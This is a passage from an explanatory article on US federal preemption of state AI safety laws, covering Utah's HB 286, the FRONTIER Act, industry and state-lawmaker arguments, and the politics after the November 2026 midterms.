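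Utah's HB 286, written by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, was closer to the frontier laws. It used California's compute and revenue thresholds and required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents. It also required child protection plans for some chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

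HB 286 failed although its main duties were close to those California had enacted. Its whistleblower and child-safety provisions may have cost it some support, but the White House letter said no amendment could save it. Republican voters did not seem to mind Fiefia's bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the legislation next session.

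### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

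The figure has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, which is aimed mainly at a few frontier-safety statutes. The same is true of an example that Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gave at a panel in Washington on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he complained of state laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. The difficulty is real, but the FRONTIER Act expressly lets states keep their age-verification rules. Schruers also worried about small businesses, but the frontier laws exempt most of them.

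The better argument for federal regulation is that cyberattacks and epidemics cross state borders, and a developer cannot easily train a separate model for Illinois. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A federal agency could also hire specialists and see classified intelligence, which might be difficult for a state emergency office.

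### The case for state authority

Fiefia's main argument was that states act because Congress does not. He called them "laboratories of democracy", and the FRONTIER Act offers some evidence for this. Its yearly audit closely resembles the one Illinois enacted 17 days before the bill was introduced, down to the rules on where an auditor may read documents. If Congress had frozen state laws in 2025, it would have had fewer working examples to copy.

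He also objected to a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The freeze was in the June draft, not in the FRONTIER Act, but his objection applies with more force to the Act's ban, which covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the freeze in June. They predicted that technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack state measures.

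Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum, "a federal ceiling", according to ArcaMax. Butler wants Congress to adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard and let courts set aside state rules only where they directly conflict with it.

A ceiling is most dangerous when the federal rule is weak or out of date. The Under Secretary could tighten the requirements for frameworks every year, but only Congress could extend them to smaller models that became dangerous. Until it did, the states could not impose disclosure or audit duties of their own on those models.

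### After the midterm elections

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its energy and science committees on 23 July, and its record showed no further action by 9 September. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

In November the Democrats won both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems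 help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

Someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". California's law allows more time to report incidents than the July bill does, but it protects whistleblowers and the bill does not. Courts could compare whole laws, which would mean weighing these differences against each other, or compare individual provisions, in which case California would lose its deadline but keep its whistleblower rules. Comparing provisions would be easier, but a developer would then have to follow the strictest provision from each state, which is roughly the patchwork that the industry wants to end.

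Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would set federal minimums that states could exceed. He also wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the new members take their seats in January, when any bill that has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November.

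In March, the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trahan's revision would let the states add their own burdens, so President Trump might veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Based on the November figures, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
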